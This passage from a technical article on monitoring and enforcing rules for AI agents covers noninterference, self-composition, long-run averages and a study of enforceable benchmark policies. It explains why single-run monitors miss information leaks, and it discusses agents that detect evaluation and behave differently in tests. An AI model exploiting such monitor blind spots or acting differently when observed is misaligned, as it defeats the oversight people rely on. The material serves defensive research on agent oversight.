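In this formula, low(t) stands for the public inputs, hi(t) for the private ones and obs(t) for what outsiders receive. The function D keeps the part of the private inputs that is allowed to affect the output, here which slots are free. The function α removes differences that don't matter, such as the wording of an offer. The condition is a relaxed form of noninterference, a classical requirement that secrets have no effect on what outsiders observe.

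Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges each run on its own and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this requirement. An assistant that always offers slot 10 complies, and so does one that always offers slot 11, so the monitor has to accept both runs in the table. Every other run could also come from a compliant assistant, so the monitor can never raise an alarm, even with more memory or a better language model.

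They also tested nine language models as judges on calendar runs like these. When the judges saw one step at a time, eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked a step in 3 of 30 trials. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17. The researchers chose pairs of runs that expose the leak, so the test doesn't show how well the models would find leaks in ordinary logs.

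### Does the agent behave the same in tests?

The requirement "The agent behaves the same in tests and in deployment" has the same form, with whether the agent is being tested taking the place of the secret. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) models whether the agent is being evaluated or deployed as a hidden variable that the agent may infer from its observations and act on. If an agent refuses a harmful request during a test, that run doesn't show what it would have done in deployment.

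A tester can compare two runs of the same task that give the agent different clues about whether it is being tested. Changing these clues is harder than changing a calendar entry, because the agent may use clues that the tester hasn't noticed. The agent might then take both runs for tests and behave well in both.

### Running several copies side by side

One way to enforce such a requirement is to compare runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation shows in at most k finite traces, and extending those traces or adding others cannot repair it. The calendar requirement is 2-safety because two runs are enough to show a leak.

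A system satisfies a k-safety hyperproperty exactly when k copies of it, running in parallel, satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property. Running the copies together is called self-composition. Each letter of the combined run contains one letter from each copy, so the office assistant's four letters become 16 pairs when k = 2. A finite automaton can then check the pairs. If both copies of the calendar assistant receive the same authorised information and act in step, the automaton needs only two states, "same so far" and "violated". If one copy could make many offers before the other made its first, the shield would have to store those offers or make the faster copy wait.

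*Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) uses parity games to construct mechanisms that observe and correct a fixed number of traces at once. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018), Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues also study traces that arrive one after another. The monitor then has to keep earlier traces for comparison, and their number may grow without bound. Their method keeps fewer traces and stores shared beginnings only once.

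A shield for the calendar assistant would have to give the second copy a different, invented reason for the busy slot. It would also have to simulate the environment's replies to that copy, which must not send real emails. One comparison may still miss a leak. If the assistant behaves the same way for a dentist's appointment and an ordinary meeting, comparing the two doesn't show whether it would leak an interview.

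Language models also make random choices, so two runs can differ by chance. *PACE* (2026) uses a probabilistic form of noninterference as a standard for tool-using agents, without claiming to achieve it. Under this standard, two contexts that differ only in the secret should produce outputs that observers can tell apart by at most a small margin. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can settle with certainty whether an arbitrary randomised agent's output depends on a secret.

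Samples can still give a statistical bound. Pandey and colleagues found no leak in 80 test episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which puts the leak rate at no more than 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis wrongly reported a leak because the program reacted to a difference in phrasing, even though the assistant had offered the same slots, so the choice of α matters in practice. Judging by the published designs, none of the six agent guardrails they surveyed compares runs.

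Some hyperproperties are not k-safety for any k. Generalised noninterference, for example, allows random choices but requires that, for any two runs, there is a third with the private inputs of the first and the outsider's view of the second. If the assistant offers slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in another, both offers must be possible whatever the reason for the busy slot. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that adding the missing run repairs a violation, so a finite log can never prove that a violation occurred.

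Blocking can even cause a leak under this kind of requirement. Suppose the assistant chooses between slots 10 and 11 at random, and a shield blocks slot 11 whenever the user has an interview. An offer of slot 11 then reveals that the user has no interview. Clarkson and Schneider give an abstract example in which removing some of a system's possible runs makes its output reveal a secret bit.

### Enforcing a stricter rule on single traces

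A shield can instead enforce a stricter rule on single traces, such as the read-approve-send rule, though it will block some actions needlessly. Suppose two runs differ only in the contents of one private record, and the agent always makes the same choice when it has the same information. The runs are identical until the agent reads the record. After that, the shield blocks every send until a human clears the data, so outsiders receive the same messages in both runs at least until the first approval.

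The rule also blocks harmless messages, such as a lunch order unrelated to the record. It works poorly for the calendar assistant, which has to read the calendar before it can offer a slot, so every offer would need approval.

Taint tracking, a less strict method, labels private values and blocks messages that contain information copied or computed from them. It would catch an email that mentions the interview but miss the choice between slots 10 and 11, because the assistant may disclose that both are free.

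For the calendar, the best solution is probably to give the assistant only the list of free slots when it writes the offer, so that the offer can't depend on the reasons. Pandey and colleagues point out that this may require an extra run and loses any benefit of the private information. For example, the assistant could no longer leave extra time after an interview.

### Long-run averages

A long-run average within one run does depend on a single trace, but a finite part of that trace usually can't settle it. An example is the rule "in the long run, at most half of the steps are sends". After any finite trace, the agent could stop sending forever, which would bring the long-run share down to zero. The rule therefore has no bad prefixes, which makes it a liveness property.

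No finite trace settles the long-run average response time either. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) shows that after any finite trace, the average can still become zero, if all later requests get immediate answers, or infinite, if one request never gets an answer.

The rule about sends isn't omega-regular either. A finite algebra has finitely many values, so for some i < j it gives the same value to i sends in a row as to j sends in a row. It then gives the same value to (s^i o^i)^ω and (s^j o^i)^ω, where s is a send and o is any other action. Sends make up exactly half of the first trace and more than half of the second, so the algebra gives the wrong verdict on one of them.

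A limit on an average can have bad prefixes if some events permanently change how the run is scored. Suppose the assistant can switch to a backup server but never switch back, and every answer from that server takes two minutes. After the switch, an average below one minute is impossible, so a shield can enforce that limit only by blocking the switch. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (2025) describes a construction that finds the best values still achievable in different parts of an automaton, which would reveal such a switch.

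In other cases, the designer can replace the average with a stricter safety rule, such as the limit on maximum response time that Clarkson and Schneider mention. For sends, a shield could store up to 50 credits, adding one for each step that isn't a send and using one for each send. In any part of the run, sends can outnumber other steps by at most 50, so their long-run share is at most half. This shield needs only 51 good states, but it blocks an agent that repeatedly does 1,000 steps of research and then sends 1,000 emails, even though that agent obeys the original rule.

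### Intent and harm from permitted steps

A rule such as "never deceive a customer" refers to intent, which a trace doesn't record. Two agents can quote the same wrong price, one by mistake and the other on purpose, and produce identical traces. A designer has to restate the requirement as a rule about events, such as "never quote a price that differs from the database". This rule also blocks honest mistakes, and it misses lies about anything other than prices.

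Harm can also build up from steps that are individually permitted. The trace may contain enough information to detect this harm, but someone has to specify which combination or total is harmful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a move from monitoring single actions to monitoring whole sequences of them.

Pandey and colleagues tested a rule of this kind with a calendar task in which the user had agreed to a limited total disclosure. Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every step passed its own check. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. With a guard that tracked the total disclosure, it never did, and that guard blocked nothing in 120 control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. The success of the guard that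 tracked total disclosure is unsurprising, since it enforced exactly the limit that the test measured. Choosing the right limit for a real workflow is harder.

### How many written requirements can a program enforce?

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* offers some evidence on how many requirements are precise enough to enforce. The researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents and found that 85% had no concrete policy: 49 had no policy at all, and 19 had only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Researchers choose what benchmarks test, so the share may be different for companies' own policies.

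The researchers then examined three policies in detail. They classified each requirement by whether ordinary code could enforce it. They wrote and tested code for the requirements they judged enforceable, except some medical rules that needed expert knowledge.

| Policy | Author | Requirements | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline customer service | benchmark developers | 51 | 42 (82%) |
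| CAR-bench, in-car assistant | benchmark developers | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench, medical records | language models | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The overall figure of 74% depends heavily on the medical policy, which the researchers had language models write because the benchmark had none. Without it, the figure is 86%. Simple checks, such as checking that a customer owns a ticket before cancelling it, are enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. The other five need temporal logic or information-flow control. The study does not address how hard it is to rule out indirect leaks like the one in the calendar example.

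The next table shows how the checks affected task success.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Task success, without → with checks |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |

The checks prevented all violations of the rules they covered, which their design guarantees. Only the last two improvements in task success are statistically significant. With the medical benchmark's original, more general tools, GPT-5 completed 64% of tasks without the checks, which is not significantly different from 67%. The researchers suggest the checks can help because the agent can see from the error messages what it did wrong and try a permitted alternative.

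A requirement can be symbolically enforceable without being finite-state. For example, the program that checks a ticket's owner can query a database with any number of customers and tickets. If the labelling function runs that query, a finite recogniser needs only two letters, as with the online shop's refund rule. Most of the 93 requirements would then probably need very little memory, because they concern a single call.

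Memory also doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for the other 33 requirements. They concern the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, an airline agent must ask for the customer's details before the trip details. An automaton needs only a few states to track this order, but the shield also has to recognise from free text what the agent is asking for.

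A designer can sometimes avoid that judgement by changing the rule. The airline policy says not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. The study suggests blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can easily check this new rule, but the rule would turn away a customer who writes "I want my money back".
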